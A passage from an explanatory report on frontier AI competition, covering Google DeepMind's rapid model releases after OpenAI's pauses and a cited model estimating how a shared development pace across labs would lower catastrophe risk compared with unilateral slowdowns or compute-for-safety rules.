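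Google DeepMind kept releasing new models, and by 18 November it had released four in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. OpenAI itself released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. Google had probably been working on some of its models since before September, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the warnings or took advantage of the pauses. Ding notes that to tell whether a rival has sped up or slowed down, one has to compare its actions with its earlier schedule, which outsiders rarely know.

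In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a shared limit could add. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the same stage of AI development as in Gan's earlier model. If they agreed on the pace that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopted that pace, its rivals would slow down only partway toward it, and the risk would fall much less.

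These figures depend on assumptions about how useful safety research is and how much labs gain by winning. But in the model, safety rules that don't limit speed reduce the risk far less than holding all labs to a common pace. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only to about 54 percent. The accord doesn't require even that, and OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks.
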